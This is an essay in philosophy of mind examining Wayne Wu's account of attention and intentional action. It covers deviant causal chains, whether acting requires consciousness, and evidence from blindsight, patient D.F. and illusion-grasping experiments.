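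Watzl also doubted that the central executive controls routine actions. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasting downhill is guiding the car even when she makes no adjustments, because she is ready to step in. Walking to the kitchen in the morning is similar, and psychologists usually think practiced actions need little or no executive control. If guidance requires the executive to be active at the time, many ordinary actions are unguided, but if readiness is enough, it is much less clear that the executive is doing anything.

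Wu's account handles such cases more easily. An intention can persist and keep one link more likely than the others without any effort from the agent, so she can coast downhill intentionally while leaving most of the details automatic. But Buehler gives a reason for calling the guidance hers, namely that it draws on a system that coordinates her other systems in pursuit of her goals. Wu could borrow this reason. His later view that an intention is a kind of working memory already connects it to the central executive, and he could say that C's selecting counts as part of her action when the central executive has set C's task. He would have to give up the claim that she thereby attends to everything C registers, or argue for it separately.

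Buehler conjectures that all agents have some central structure that coordinates their subsystems, though not necessarily a central executive. He allows that in a single-celled organism this structure might be the cell membrane. His conjecture covers many more creatures than one requiring a central executive would, but "coordinates" is loose enough that it may also cover things that don't act.

### The nervous climber

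An intention can belong entirely to the agent and still cause what she intended without her controlling it. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. As Wu tells it, a climber is holding another man on a rope and intends to let go. The intention so unnerves him that his hand loosens and the man falls. The climber's intention caused the movement he intended, but he didn't let go intentionally.

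This case is harder than Roderick Chisholm's case of the nephew, who never used the sight of his uncle to steer toward him. The climber only has to open his hand, and he doesn't need to look at anything to do that.

In *Experts and Deviants*, Wu answers that the climber faces a Selection Problem about his own body. He could move many parts of it. To relax his hand on purpose, he has to select its current state, which he senses from the inside, to inform its next state. When nervousness loosens his grip, his intention doesn't link the two states in this way. Wu believes that in the normal case the climber would unconsciously attend to his hand. He expects many readers to doubt this, so he offers a weaker claim. Even if a subpersonal system does the selecting, the intention normally influences that system, and in the climber's case the normal influence is missing.

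The weaker claim is sensible, but it changes the role of the subject. In the 2011 paper, Wu argued that an agent wouldn't be acting if a subsystem selected the width of the glass without her. Here he allows that the climber could control his hand even if a subsystem selected its position, as long as his intention directed the process. The same condition ought to be enough in the glass case. Control would then depend on whether the agent's intention governs the selection, not on whether she, as a whole person, does the selecting.

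Wu also varies Chisholm's case. The nephew is speeding to his uncle's house when a man in a brightly colored fur coat catches his eye. Drivers tend to steer where they look, so he veers into the man, who is his uncle. This time his attention to his uncle does guide the car. But the coat, rather than his intention, directed his attention, so he still lacks control. Attention that guides an action therefore gives the agent control only if the agent's intention directs it.

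There is good evidence that intentions normally guide selection. In a study that Alfred Yarbus published in 1967, people looked at a painting with different instructions. Their eyes lingered on the figures when they had to remember the clothes, and on the faces when they had to estimate how long a man in the painting had been away. The painting stayed the same, so the change in task explains the change in where they looked.

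But an intention can also direct attention by accident. Suppose the nephew sees his uncle ahead and intends to run him down. The intention frightens him so badly that he can't look away, and the car veers into his uncle and kills him before the nephew turns the wheel on purpose. The nephew's intention caused him to attend to his uncle, and his uncle's position guided the steering, but he still doesn't seem to have killed his uncle intentionally.

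Wu would probably say that fear, rather than his intention, directed the nephew's attention here. That sounds right, but the intention caused the fear. Wu also holds that an intention with a different content would favor a different link. This doesn't help much, because fear could produce the same pattern. If the nephew had intended to kill his aunt, he might have been unable to look away from her. Wu's condition for control requires the intention to direct "appropriate" coupling between what the agent attends to and what she does. The word "appropriate" has to exclude the frightened nephew, just as "in the right way" had to exclude the original one.

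A merely sufficient condition also can't show that deviant cases lack control, because an agent who fails to meet it might have control for some other reason. To explain why the climber lacks control, Wu needs the condition to be necessary too.

In 2011, Wu complained that action theorists relied on guidance without giving a substantive account of it. He then relied on it himself and acknowledged that someone still had to supply the account, which he called a "promissory note". *Experts and Deviants* supplies part of that account. When a person reaches for something, information about its position sets where her hand goes, so if the object were a few inches to the left, her hand would move to the left as well. A frightened climber's hand, by contrast, goes slack in much the same way wherever it is on the rope. This is a useful account of how a perceived target guides a movement rather than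 just setting it off.

Wu's account doesn't explain how an intention guides attention. He compares an intention to switches that send a train down one track rather than another, but fear or habit could set the same switches. For that half of the process, he has moved the problem from the link between intention and movement to the link between intention and attention, which psychologists at least know how to study.

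## Does any part of the account require consciousness?

Wu's condition for control mentions an intention, the attention it directs and the response that attention guides, but not what any of this is like for the agent. In his 2013 paper on zombie agency, Wu defended the further claim that some actions have unconscious parts. For example, a woman might see a glass perfectly well but have no experience of the exact width to which her fingers open. The claim that a being with no experience at all could act intentionally is much bolder. It doesn't follow from the absence of experience in Wu's account, or from the discovery that people's actions have unconscious parts.

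### The conditions one at a time

Wu's inputs are "intentional states of the subject". "Intentional" here means about something, as a memory of Berlin is about Berlin, rather than done on purpose. Wu adds that "there is no requirement that the states at issue be conscious". In the *Précis*, he describes an input as a mental "taking", which can be an experience or an attitude such as a belief. Some of the inputs he listed in 2011, such as pain, are arguably always conscious. But someone can type a password from a memory that she couldn't put into words, so an input doesn't have to be an experience.

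A bodily response, such as a movement of the hand, doesn't entail experience either. Some mental responses do, such as bringing an image of one's mother's face to consciousness or making an oboe stand out from the other instruments. A being without experience couldn't do these things, nor could it introspect its experiences, which is the subject of the last chapter of *Movements of the Mind*. These examples show that such a being couldn't perform some actions, but they don't show that it couldn't act at all.

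Wu also thinks that a person has to be conscious of something to act *attentively*. He discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of driving attentively down a narrow street. Peacocke pointed out that someone who isn't driving could attend to the same parked cars, so driving attentively must involve more than attending to them. Wu explains the difference by how the driver's selections fit together, but he adds in a footnote that if she weren't consciously attending to something like a parked car, she would be driving inattentively. On this view, a driver with no conscious experience couldn't drive attentively, even if she might steer safely past the cars.

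A link between an input and a response consists in what the agent could do, and guidance consists largely in what she would do if the target were somewhere else. These facts about other possible situations don't entail that she experiences anything in the actual one.

It is less clear whether intention requires consciousness. An intention can keep a driver on her route while she thinks about something else, so it doesn't have to occupy her conscious thoughts. But its content may depend on consciousness. In *Reference and Consciousness* (2002), the philosopher John Campbell argued that to understand a phrase like "that mug", said of something in view, a person has to attend to the thing consciously. If he is right, the tea maker can't form an intention to use *that* mug without experiencing the mug. Wu might answer that seeing the mug unconsciously is enough, or that her intention could pick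 it out another way, perhaps as the mug at a certain place on the shelf. He would have to argue for either answer, because allowing inputs to be unconscious doesn't settle what an intention can be about.

Finally, a subject has to do the selecting. Wu defines a subject as whatever has psychological states. This definition doesn't explicitly require experience, but it also leaves open what makes a state psychological.

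### Minds that could never be conscious

Wu's conditions don't mention consciousness, but they apply only to subjects who perceive, remember and intend. If only conscious beings can do these things, then only conscious beings can act, on Wu's account. Similarly, a school rule that lets only parents vote at a meeting excludes two-year-olds without mentioning age.

Wu gives a general reason to doubt that attention has to be conscious. We already accept that thoughts, desires, moods and perceptions can be conscious or unconscious, and he sees no reason why attention should be an exception. This is a sensible point about people, but people who have unconscious desires also have conscious ones, so their case doesn't show that a being could have *only* unconscious desires.

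The philosopher John Searle argued that no being could. He held that a state is mental only if it is conscious or is the kind of state that could become conscious. His argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) goes roughly as follows:

1. A belief or desire represents its object in a particular way. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O, if she doesn't know that they are the same thing.
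2. Facts about her behavior and her neurons don't determine which way she represents it. Reaching for the glass fits either desire.
3. When she consciously wants water, her conscious thought determines it.
4. While her desire is unconscious, all that exists is her brain and what it is able to produce.
5. So an unconscious desire is a desire *for water* only because it could become a conscious desire for water.

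Searle can accept that actions have unconscious parts, since a sleeping person still has beliefs that she could bring to mind if she woke up. But he has to deny that a being that could never be conscious has any beliefs, perceptions or intentions. Such a being would have no inputs in Wu's sense, and no intention to bias it toward one response. Searle's view also raises a problem for Wu in the case of the glass. If the visual component registers the glass's width in a way that could never become conscious, then on Searle's view this registering isn't a mental state, so it can't be one of the woman's inputs.

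Step 2 is the easiest to doubt. A single reach fits both a desire for water and a desire for H₂O, but her behavior across many situations might fit only one. If she has never heard of H₂O, she will ignore a bottle with that label however thirsty she is. Searle would answer that such behavior is only evidence of what she wants. But while she is asleep, something about her brain must explain why, if she woke up, she would think of water and not of H₂O. If her brain can have this feature while she is unconscious, it isn't obvious why a creature that is never conscious couldn't have it too. Searle would say the feature is mental only because it could produce a conscious thought, but his critics have little reason to grant that. To establish that a being without experience could act, Wu would need a theory of what makes a state represent something, and his account of action doesn't include one.

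### Attention and rational control

Smithies and some other critics think that attention itself requires consciousness. In his blog post *What is Attention?*, Wu recalls that a journal rejected one of his papers partly because a referee thought attention was obviously conscious. Mole argues in *Attention and Consciousness* that common sense supports the referee. We catch someone's attention to influence what they are conscious of, and we expect them to know what they are attending to without having to work it out. Wu has to reject both expectations in cases of automatic attention. This is awkward for him, because his own account also appeals to what everyone knows about attention.

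In *Attention is Rational-Access Consciousness* (2011), Declan Smithies argues that attention is a mode of consciousness, and his argument doesn't depend on common sense. He claims that attention is what makes information fully accessible for the rational control of thought and action, and that what makes information accessible in this way is a distinctive mode of consciousness.

Suppose someone sees a "wet paint" sign on a bench. She can use this information to decide not to sit down, to warn a friend, or to conclude that the painters have been there. When she reaches for a glass, its exact width may guide her fingers without her experiencing it. If so, she can't use the width to work out whether the glass will fit in a cupboard. Wu counts both pieces of information as selected for action, provided that she does the selecting. For Smithies, only the information on the sign is available for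 rational control, so only the sign has her attention.

In a footnote to his 2011 paper, Wu suggests a way to combine the two views. Selection for rational control could be one kind of selection for action. Smithies could then be right that this kind requires consciousness, even if attention in general does not. But Smithies can't accept the suggestion as it stands, since he thinks that *all* attention is conscious. He would say that the other kinds of selection for action aren't attention.

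They could settle that disagreement by using two words, but it is harder to settle which kind of selection an agent needs to act intentionally. Wu requires an agent's selections to fit her intention and help her carry it out. A stricter theorist might add that she must be able to treat what she sees as a reason. The woman reaching for the glass passes this test because she can see the glass and give its presence as a reason to reach, even if she can't do the same with its width. But if Smithies is right that rational control requires consciousness, a being with no experience would never pass.

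The obvious objection to Smithies is to his second claim. Even if people can reason only from what they consciously perceive, that may just be a fact about how human minds work, and other beings might make information available for reasoning in some other way. To rule this out, Smithies needs to show that unconscious information *couldn't* give anyone a reason, not only that people fail to use it as one.

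### Does acting for a reason require feeling?

Mogensen's *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025) discusses a similar argument by Smithies about desire. The argument starts from Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't enjoy doing it or think any good will come of it. His disposition may explain why he turns on a particular radio, but it doesn't make doing so sensible. Quinn thought the man lacks a belief that turning on radios is good in some way, whereas Smithies thinks he lacks a disposition to *feel* a desire to turn them on. If Smithies is right, desires can give reasons only to beings who can have feelings.

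Mogensen thinks that either a feeling or a belief about what is good could make the act sensible, so a being without feelings could still act for reasons if it could judge what was worth doing. He imagines an agent called Artemis, who reflects competently on her options and acts on her judgments. He argues that she is autonomous, meaning roughly that she governs her own thoughts and actions. He says the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks his conditions for autonomy require feelings, since they don't mention them. But he also considers several theories on which Artemis would need feelings anyway, and he acknowledges plausible views on which autonomy requires consciousness. Wu's conditions also need to be checked against theories on which they would require feelings or consciousness.

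The radio man sees the radio, its position guides his hand, and he may well intend to turn it on. It seems natural to say that he turns it on intentionally, though pointlessly, and Wu doesn't have to say that he acts sensibly. If acting intentionally doesn't require a good reason, or even an intelligible one, then Smithies's argument about desire doesn't show that acting intentionally requires feeling.

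### What consciousness contributes to control

In *Conscious Control over Action*, Shepherd asks how much consciousness contributes to human action. He calls an agent's control conscious if conscious states or processes make a *critical* causal contribution to it. Roughly, a contribution is critical if the agent would have less control without it in similar circumstances. She has more control the more closely her behavior matches the content of the mental states that guide it, provided no deviant causal chain is involved.

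Conscious states can contribute both to carrying out a plan and to managing it. In Shepherd's example, Peter is fighting Hook with a sword and plans to bait him into exposing his left side. Lunging, ducking and adjusting his grip are part of *implementing* the plan. Peter also has to keep track of how the plan is going, and perhaps give it up and try to escape, which Shepherd calls the *executive* side of control. Both sides continue throughout the fight, so consciousness could matter after Peter has chosen what to do.

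Shepherd counts Wu's 2013 paper among the "zombie challenges", arguments that consciousness matters less to action than we think. He replies that such an argument is interesting only if it conflicts with how action seems to us. We don't feel our vision adjusting our grip by a few millimeters, so it would hardly be surprising if we did this unconsciously. It would be much more surprising if consciousness did nothing when we moved an arm slowly and paid close attention to it. Wu can agree with all of this, because he claims only that *some* of the visual representations that guide ordinary actions are unconscious.

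Shepherd also offers evidence that attention matters to skilled movement. In a 2013 experiment by Vine and colleagues, experienced golfers attempted five-foot putts until they missed one, making 23 on average before the miss. They kept their eyes fixed for more than 800 milliseconds during the stroke on successful putts, but for only 560 milliseconds on the miss. Shepherd takes the misses to be failures of visual attention, and suggests that the attention is conscious because golfers experience themselves as focusing on the ball. He admits that unconscious states might be controlling the attention instead. The measurements fit his suggestion about consciousness no better than they fit Wu's view that attention guides action.

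Even if consciousness improves a golfer's putting, that shows only what it contributes to an agent who normally relies on it. A sighted person walks badly when suddenly in the dark, but it doesn't follow that nobody can walk well without sight. Shepherd's work is a good reason not to infer from the unconscious parts of an action that consciousness does nothing. But he leaves open whether any type of action requires a conscious contribution, and he doesn't argue that a being without consciousness couldn't act.

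### Knowing what one is doing

Someone making tea can usually say what she is doing without watching her hands. Elizabeth Anscombe thought this kind of knowledge was central to intentional action. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down everything he takes. If the man takes margarine but both his list and the detective's record say "butter", the detective has made a mistake in what he wrote, while the man has made a mistake in what he did. Anscombe compared an agent's knowledge of her action to the shopping list, because it guides what she does instead of recording it.

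She also held that the question "Why are you doing that?", understood as a request for a reason, applies to intentional actions. It doesn't apply if the agent can honestly answer that she wasn't aware of doing it. If this awareness has to be experience, then intentional action requires consciousness after all.

Wu takes up Anscombe's idea in chapter 4 of *Movements of the Mind*. In his post on the chapter, he explains that an agent's intention can directly inform what she says she is doing, so she doesn't need to observe herself. He calls this "access rather than knowledge" to avoid controversy. Her access stays up to date as she acts because her intention does. Once the tea maker settles on the blue mug, for instance, she can say that she is reaching for the blue one. Wu also describes the intention that informs her report as a type of attention to what she is doing.

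The word "access" is well chosen, because an agent can know her plan and still be wrong about her action. The driver who turns right out of habit is driving home, but if asked at that moment, she might say she is on her way to buy milk, which is still her intention.

Wu's explanation also implies that this access doesn't extend to automatic features of an action, which the agent's intention doesn't represent. The tea maker has to look at or feel her wrist to find out its angle. Markos Valaris argued in 2015 that people know more than this about their actions without observation, and that the causal theory can't explain how. Blomberg and Brozzo defend the causal theory against him in *Motor Intentions and Non-Observational Knowledge of Action*. Wu can explain some of this extra knowledge by saying that intentions become more specific during an action, but he can't explain non-observational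 knowledge of anything that stays automatic.

Nothing in this explanation requires the agent to experience her action. Her plan informs her report, and she doesn't infer what she is doing from how it feels. But that doesn't show that a being with no experience could know what it was doing. In an elevator, the setting that drives the motor might also light up an arrow. The arrow would show the elevator's direction without any sensor detecting its movement, but nobody would say that the elevator knew it was going up. The elevator also has no beliefs, doesn't understand questions and has no reason for going up, so we can't tell from this example whether consciousness is the crucial thing it lacks.

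Anscombe's "Why?" question doesn't settle this either. An agent might count as aware of what she is doing simply because she can answer the question and change course in light of her answer. Someone who thinks this awareness also requires experience needs an argument. Searle's would be enough, because on his view a being that could never be conscious has no intention to report. If his argument fails, Wu's explanation could apply to such a being as well as to the tea maker, provided the being had intentions and understood what it was saying.

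## Do experiments show people selecting targets for action without experiencing them?

The philosophical arguments don't settle whether a being with no experience at all could act. Experimenters can study the narrower question of whether a conscious person can use a target she doesn't experience to guide what she does. Wu's account allows for this, and between 2011 and 2013 he argued that it happens, citing evidence from brain damage and a visual illusion. In 2020 he withdrew a large part of that argument.

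### The cueing experiments with GY

Wu's first case was GY, the most extensively studied person with blindsight. GY lost nearly all of the left half of his primary visual cortex (V1) because of a traffic accident when he was eight. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process most of what the eyes take in, and its left half handles the right side of the visual field. GY said in an interview that he had lost "all the vision" to his right and recalled walking into lamp-posts as a boy.

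In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips describes GY's case and the abilities that gave blindsight its name. People with blindsight are often right when experimenters make them guess about things on their blind side. In some conditions, they can tell almost without error which way something is moving.

Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (1999), in *Attention without awareness in blindsight*, gave GY the spatial cueing task with targets in his blind field. He had to report as quickly as he could whether a target had appeared. Correct cues helped him detect the target, as they should have if he could direct his attention within that field.

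Some cues were symbols in the part of his visual field that GY could see. Others appeared in his blind field, and some of these directed him to a different place there. These remote cues are the most interesting for Wu. A flash might automatically draw attention to its own location, but to use it to prepare for a target elsewhere, GY had to apply what he knew about the cues. The remote cues worked whether or not they gave him some non-visual awareness that something had happened. Kentridge and colleagues concluded that selecting a place by attention can't be the same process as bringing something into conscious experience.

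*Spatial attention speeds discrimination without awareness in blindsight* (Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz, 2004) reported a harder version in which GY had to judge a target's orientation. He answered faster when a cue had shown him where the target would be, and he was no less accurate, so he wasn't trading accuracy for speed.

Wu infers that GY attended to targets he didn't experience. The instructions required GY to respond to the targets, and he did so better than chance, so he must have selected them to inform his responses. Wu takes GY's lack of experience from the standard description of blindsight and doesn't argue for it. If GY did attend to the targets and didn't experience them, a person can attend to something without being conscious of it.

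A critic could accept the results but say that GY attended only to a location. An advantage from cueing is the usual sign of attention to a location, and someone can be aware of a location without seeing anything in it. Wu answers that it would be odd to count GY's selection of the location as attention but not his selection of the target there. This is reasonable, but it relies on Wu's principle that selecting something for a task is enough for attending to it, which Buehler disputes. Whether the selection counts as attention matters less for Wu's theory of action, which requires that a target GY didn't experience informed what he did.

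GY's responses were also reports, which are very different from reaching for a glass. *Blindsight and shape perception* (1998) describes two people, each blind on the right side, who reached for objects there. Before grasping an object, they shaped their hands to its size, shape and orientation well above chance. The evidence from people without brain damage is less consistent. Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood, in *Attended but unseen*, argue that attention isn't sufficient for awareness in them either. But Sanchez-Lopez, Savazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Visuospatial Attention to Unseen Stimuli in Hemianopic Patients*, note that some studies have separated attention from awareness while others have found that they go together.

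### Could blindsight be weak conscious vision?

Phillips thinks that people with blindsight see things on their blind side, but so faintly and strangely that they don't call it seeing. His explanation uses *signal detection theory*, which distinguishes between how well a person can tell a target from background noise and how much evidence she requires before saying she saw one. The amount of evidence she requires is her *criterion*, and a cautious person sets it high.

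Suppose blank trials produce sensory signals with an average strength of 0, and trials with a target produce signals with an average strength of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A very cautious person says "yes" only when the signal is above 4, so she reports about 2 percent of the targets. An experimenter then shows her two intervals, one with a target and one without, and makes her choose which had the target. She can pick whichever interval gave the stronger signal, so she no longer needs a criterion. With the same signals, she will be right about 92 percent of the time.

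These numbers are invented, but GY's results can show the same pattern. In a 1997 experiment that Phillips discusses, a black circle flashed three times in one of two intervals, each lasting 600 milliseconds. GY was very good at choosing the right interval but often reported no awareness of the circle. Phillips thinks GY may have consciously experienced the circle, but too weakly to meet his own criterion for reporting it.

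Several findings support Phillips. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) replicated the usual signs of blindsight in a patient called GR, but a third experiment suggested that her vision was degraded and conscious. According to the review *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, blindsight seems to disappear when researchers replace a yes-or-no question with a graded scale that includes answers such as "weak experience". Another review, *The nature of blindsight*, also mentions a patient called EY who did better when researchers asked him to report being "aware" of a signal than when they asked about "seeing" it.

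One of the more recent studies, *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, tested eight patients with blindness from brain damage. All eight reported some conscious vision or other sensation in response to things in their blind field. Four did so on more than 10 percent of trials, and one of them said he "could sense there was movement". The other four did so rarely, and some of their reports came from trials in which they had looked directly at the target. A patient who experiences some targets may still respond correctly to others that she doesn't experience.

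Blindsight is called *type-1* when a person reports no awareness and *type-2* when she reports some. In *Type-2 Blindsight*, Foley and Kentridge say that most people with blindsight have both, depending on factors such as how bright the target is and how suddenly it appears. Even in type-2 cases, it isn't clear that the experience is visual. One person compared it to a finger pointing through the screen. This complicates Wu's use of GY, since a person who only feels that something has happened may be conscious of the target in some way, even if she doesn't see it.

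Other results are harder for Phillips to explain. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) tested two macaques with damage to V1 on one side. The monkeys used eye movements to answer either a forced-choice question or a yes-or-no question about identical targets. They were more sensitive in the forced-choice task, even on a measure of sensitivity that removes the effect of a cautious criterion. They showed no such difference for faint targets on their normal side, so damaged vision doesn't seem to be just a fainter version of normal vision.

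GY shows a similar mismatch. He could locate low-contrast targets on his blind side better than chance. When targets on his good side were close to the limit of what he could see, he reported more awareness of them than of the blind-side targets, but he located them no better than chance unless a cue told him when to expect them.

Phillips's account offers an explanation for a gap that remains after correcting for caution. If a person's criterion shifts from trial to trial, her yes-or-no answers become noisier, so she looks less sensitive than she is. Phillips holds that people with blindsight have unstable criteria for static targets, and that his hypothesis can explain why. Foley and Kentridge report that bias can't entirely explain the gap between performance and awareness with static targets, though it might with moving ones.

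Awareness can also exceed performance. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* describes a study of 17 patients by Garric and colleagues. Four could sense that a target was there but couldn't identify it, and three of those four also performed at chance when detecting it in a forced-choice task. This makes it less plausible that the strength of a single signal determines both what patients can do and what they report.

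There is decent evidence that people with blindsight perform better than their reported experience would predict. But to show that attention to a target doesn't require consciousness of it, Wu needs cases in which the person has *no* experience of the target, and Phillips's challenge to the claim that blindsight provides such cases is still serious.

### Three theses about zombie action

Evidence about a few people with brain damage also leaves open how much unconscious vision guides everyone else. In *The Case for Zombie Agency*, Wu separates three claims about "mundane" bodily actions, such as reaching for a glass:

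- The *Minimal Thesis*: some of the visual representations that directly guide these actions are unconscious.
- The *Strong Thesis*: most of them are.
- The *Total Thesis*: all of the mental representations that guide these actions are unconscious.

The Minimal and Strong Theses concern only vision. A person could therefore satisfy the Strong Thesis while consciously intending to pick up a glass and consciously seeing it. The Total Thesis also covers intentions and memories. Wu says that if the Total Thesis is true, philosophical zombies, which have no consciousness at all, are agents.

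Wu defended only the Minimal Thesis in 2013. He pointed out that conscious vision has a large role even in Milner and Goodale's theory, the theory of vision most favorable to zombie action. On their view, the *ventral stream*, which runs from the early visual areas into the temporal lobe, serves thought and produces conscious vision. The *dorsal stream*, which runs into the parietal lobe, guides movement and contributes nothing to experience. But they also say that the ventral stream helps when someone plans how much force to apply with her fingertips, acts after a delay or moves in an unfamiliar way. Other researchers think the ventral stream is involved at every level of planning a movement, though Milner and Goodale strongly disagree.

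### Grasping a disk during an illusion

Wu's main evidence for the Minimal Thesis came from an experiment that Angela Haffenden and Goodale published in 1998. They used the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a disk inside a ring of small circles looks larger than an identical disk inside a ring of large circles.

Participants did two tasks with their thumb and index finger. In one, they reached out and grasped a disk. The fingers open widest about 70 percent of the way to an object, and normally open wider for larger objects, so Haffenden and Goodale measured this maximum opening to find out what size was guiding the hand. In the other task, participants held their fingers apart to show how large the disk looked before grasping it.

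In both tasks, participants held down a button that kept the lights on. The lights went out when they released it to move, so they couldn't adjust their fingers by watching them approach the disk. Wu also notes that the analysis included only trials in which participants experienced the illusion.

When estimating size, participants held their fingers farther apart for the disk that looked larger, and this difference was statistically significant. When they reached for a disk, the illusion had no statistically significant effect on how far their fingers opened.

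Wu argues from these results to unconscious vision. His argument runs roughly as follows, with invented sizes:

1. As a participant begins to reach, the visual state that guides her hand represents the disk as 30 mm wide.
2. At the same moment, the conscious visual state behind her estimate represents it as 32 mm wide.
3. Suppose that the state guiding her hand is conscious too.
4. Then she consciously represents the disk as both 30 mm and 32 mm wide, so it looks both sizes to her.
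5. But it doesn't look both sizes.
6. So the state guiding her hand isn't conscious.

Step 1 requires only that the size guiding the hand, accurate or not, stay the same while the disk's apparent size changes. For step 2, Wu reasons that if participants had always consciously seen the disk as the size that guided their grasp, their estimates would have stayed the same too.

The argument depends heavily on step 1, which rests on the absence of a significant difference. An experiment can miss a small effect because people's movements vary too much from trial to trial. And finding a significant effect in one task but not in another doesn't show that the two effects differ significantly. Wu mentions systematic criticisms of this research, including a 2008 paper by Volker Franz and Karl Gegenfurtner subtitled "Consistent data and no dissociation", but sets them aside. If those critics are right,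 the illusion affects the hand as well as the estimate, and the contradiction in step 4 doesn't arise.

Timing is also a problem, because participants didn't grasp and estimate at the same moment. Wu replies that the displays and viewing conditions were the same in both tasks, so it is reasonable to attribute both visual states to a participant at once. He suggests in a footnote that measuring both in a single task might have been better.

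### D.F. and Mole's reply

Wu applied the same argument to D.F., a patient who can see colors and textures but not shapes. She has damage to an area of the ventral stream that processes shape. She does no better than chance when researchers ask her to show the angle of a slot by turning her hand, but when they ask her to put something through the slot, she turns her hand almost as accurately as people without brain damage.

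The state that guides D.F.'s posting represents the slot's angle. Wu reasons that if this state were conscious, the slot should look to her as if it had a definite angle. It doesn't, so Wu concludes that the state is unconscious.

Christopher Mole, whose 2009 paper Wu was answering, thinks the slot's angle *does* figure in D.F.'s experience. His *Embodied Demonstratives* (2013) explains this by comparing two ways of telling someone about a slot. A speaker can say that it is vertical, or make a posting gesture and say that it is angled so that one should reach for it *thus*. Mole proposes that D.F. sees the slot only in the second way, so that her experience guides her hand but doesn't help her compare the slot with a line or describe its angle.

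Mole treats the illusion in the same way. A participant sees the disk as *so big*, which she can show with her fingers, and also as something to grasp *thus*. The two sizes differ, but she doesn't notice the conflict because she represents them in different ways. Mole therefore accepts that she consciously represents the disk as two sizes at once, and rejects Wu's claim that it doesn't look that way.

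People do miss contradictions like this. Someone might believe that a shelf is 70 inches high and also that it is 180 centimeters high without noticing the conflict. Wu had objected that a gesture comes too late to explain what a person sees before she moves, especially when the lights go out as soon as she starts. Mole answers that the gesture doesn't have to come first. A pianist can hear that a chord is playable *thus*, with the fingers in a certain position, before touching the keys.

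Mole's answer is convincing on timing, and it shows that Wu needed a better reason to deny that the disk looks two sizes. But it doesn't show that a conscious representation of size guides the hand. An unconscious one could guide it in exactly the same way, and participants would give the same reports.

In a 2006 study by Thomas Schenk and Milner, D.F. could tell a square from a rectangle better than chance when she was about to reach for it, even if she answered before her hand moved. Mole took this to show that she had a visual experience of its shape. Wu replied that she might have been imagining the movement, or sensing her brain's command to make it. Mole thinks her reach would then be a zombie action only in name, since she would still be conscious of something that could guide her. He is right that this would be a much less surprising kind of zombie action, but Wu's narrower claim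 that the *visual* state is unconscious could still be true.

Mole also thinks that neither the Minimal nor the Strong Thesis conflicts with common sense. Common sense holds that a person picks up a disk because she is conscious of it, and this could be true even if her conscious seeing worked through many unconscious representations. Milner and Goodale make a more provocative claim, that conscious seeing happens alongside the control of movement and typically contributes nothing to it. The Minimal Thesis still matters for Wu's account, because if it is true and the representations in question belong to the agent, some inputs that guide her actions are unconscious.

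### Why Wu changed his mind

By 2020 Wu had concluded that neither the illusion nor D.F. supports the Minimal Thesis. He acknowledges in a footnote to *Is Vision for Action Unconscious?* that he is refuting his own previous view. He had assumed that if the vision guiding someone's hand were conscious, she could notice it. He now thinks Milner and Goodale's own theory gives a reason to reject this assumption.

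Wu starts from how people find out what they see. Someone looking for her keys searches the table, judges that they aren't there, and can then report that she doesn't see them. Her report draws on the same visual attention as her judgment. On Milner and Goodale's theory, the vision that informs judgments depends on the ventral stream. So her reports about what she sees also depend on it, and they don't tell us what is going on in the dorsal stream.

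When D.F. says she can't see the slot's angle, she may therefore be right about the vision that her damaged ventral stream supports. But her report gives no information about whether the vision guiding her hand is conscious, because nothing links that vision to her judgment. Wu compares her to someone trying to say, from another room, whether her keys are on the dining table. Without some other source of information, that person can only guess.

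The same reasoning undermines step 5 of the illusion argument. If participants can't introspect the size that guides their grasp, their failure to notice two sizes doesn't show that they experience only one. Wu acknowledges that if the new argument is correct, his earlier assumption about introspection was mistaken. This leaves the Minimal Thesis without the support he gave it in 2013, but the thesis could still be true.

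Many people will find it strange that D.F. could have an experience of the slot that she can never notice or describe. Wu replies that no experiment has shown that conscious states must be available for thought or report. To test this, a researcher would have to remove a person's access to a visual state and then check whether the experience had gone too, but checking requires the access that was removed. Wu compares this to asking whether a refrigerator light is on when the door is shut, if nobody knows how refrigerators work.

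The argument depends on how separate the two streams are. Wu noted in 2013 that they are anatomically connected and probably exchange information. D.F. can name shapes when she is about to reach, which also suggests that some information used for action can influence her reports. If so, her denials might be at least weak evidence about the vision that guides her hand.

Wu extends the argument to people with blindsight who make accurate movements toward things they say they can't see. He doesn't name GY here, but the argument also affects GY's case. In 2011, Wu accepted that GY had no experience of the targets because GY said so and because this was the standard view. Without V1, the ventral stream receives little of its normal input from the blind side. GY's reports may have correctly reflected low activity in the ventral stream while some other visual state, perhaps a conscious one, guided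 his response.

Unlike someone posting a card through a slot, however, GY had to say whether a target was present or which way it was oriented. On Wu's description, such answers are conceptual responses, so some link must have carried information about the target to GY's judgment. It is therefore less obvious that he lacked introspective access to the state that guided him. The 2020 argument casts doubt on GY's denials without fully explaining them away. Phillips's objection doesn't depend on this detail, since he thinks GY had access to a weak experience and was too cautious to report it.

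Wu also proposed that researchers take seriously the principle that any visual state that guides an intentional action is conscious, which would reverse his earlier view. If it is true, GY consciously sees his targets and D.F. consciously sees the slot, whatever they say. Wu doesn't claim to have established the principle. He says only that the evidence against it relied on introspection where introspection is unreliable.

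### Can an unconscious signal set an intention?

All of these experiments concern inputs. Wu's account of intentional action also requires an intention, and in 2011 he connected intentions to what psychologists call a *task set*, a readiness to respond to certain things in certain ways because of one's goals. If a signal a person didn't notice could change her task set, an unconscious event could play part of the role Wu assigns to intention.

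Rahnev, Huang and Lau (2012) describe two experiments of this kind. In one, unconscious primes prepared participants for the wrong task, and participants then used brain resources suited to that task instead of the assigned one. In the other, by van Gaal and colleagues (2008), participants had to respond unless they received a "no-go" signal. The experimenters followed some of these signals with a second shape that kept participants from consciously perceiving them. The hidden signals still slowed participants and made them more likely to withhold their response.

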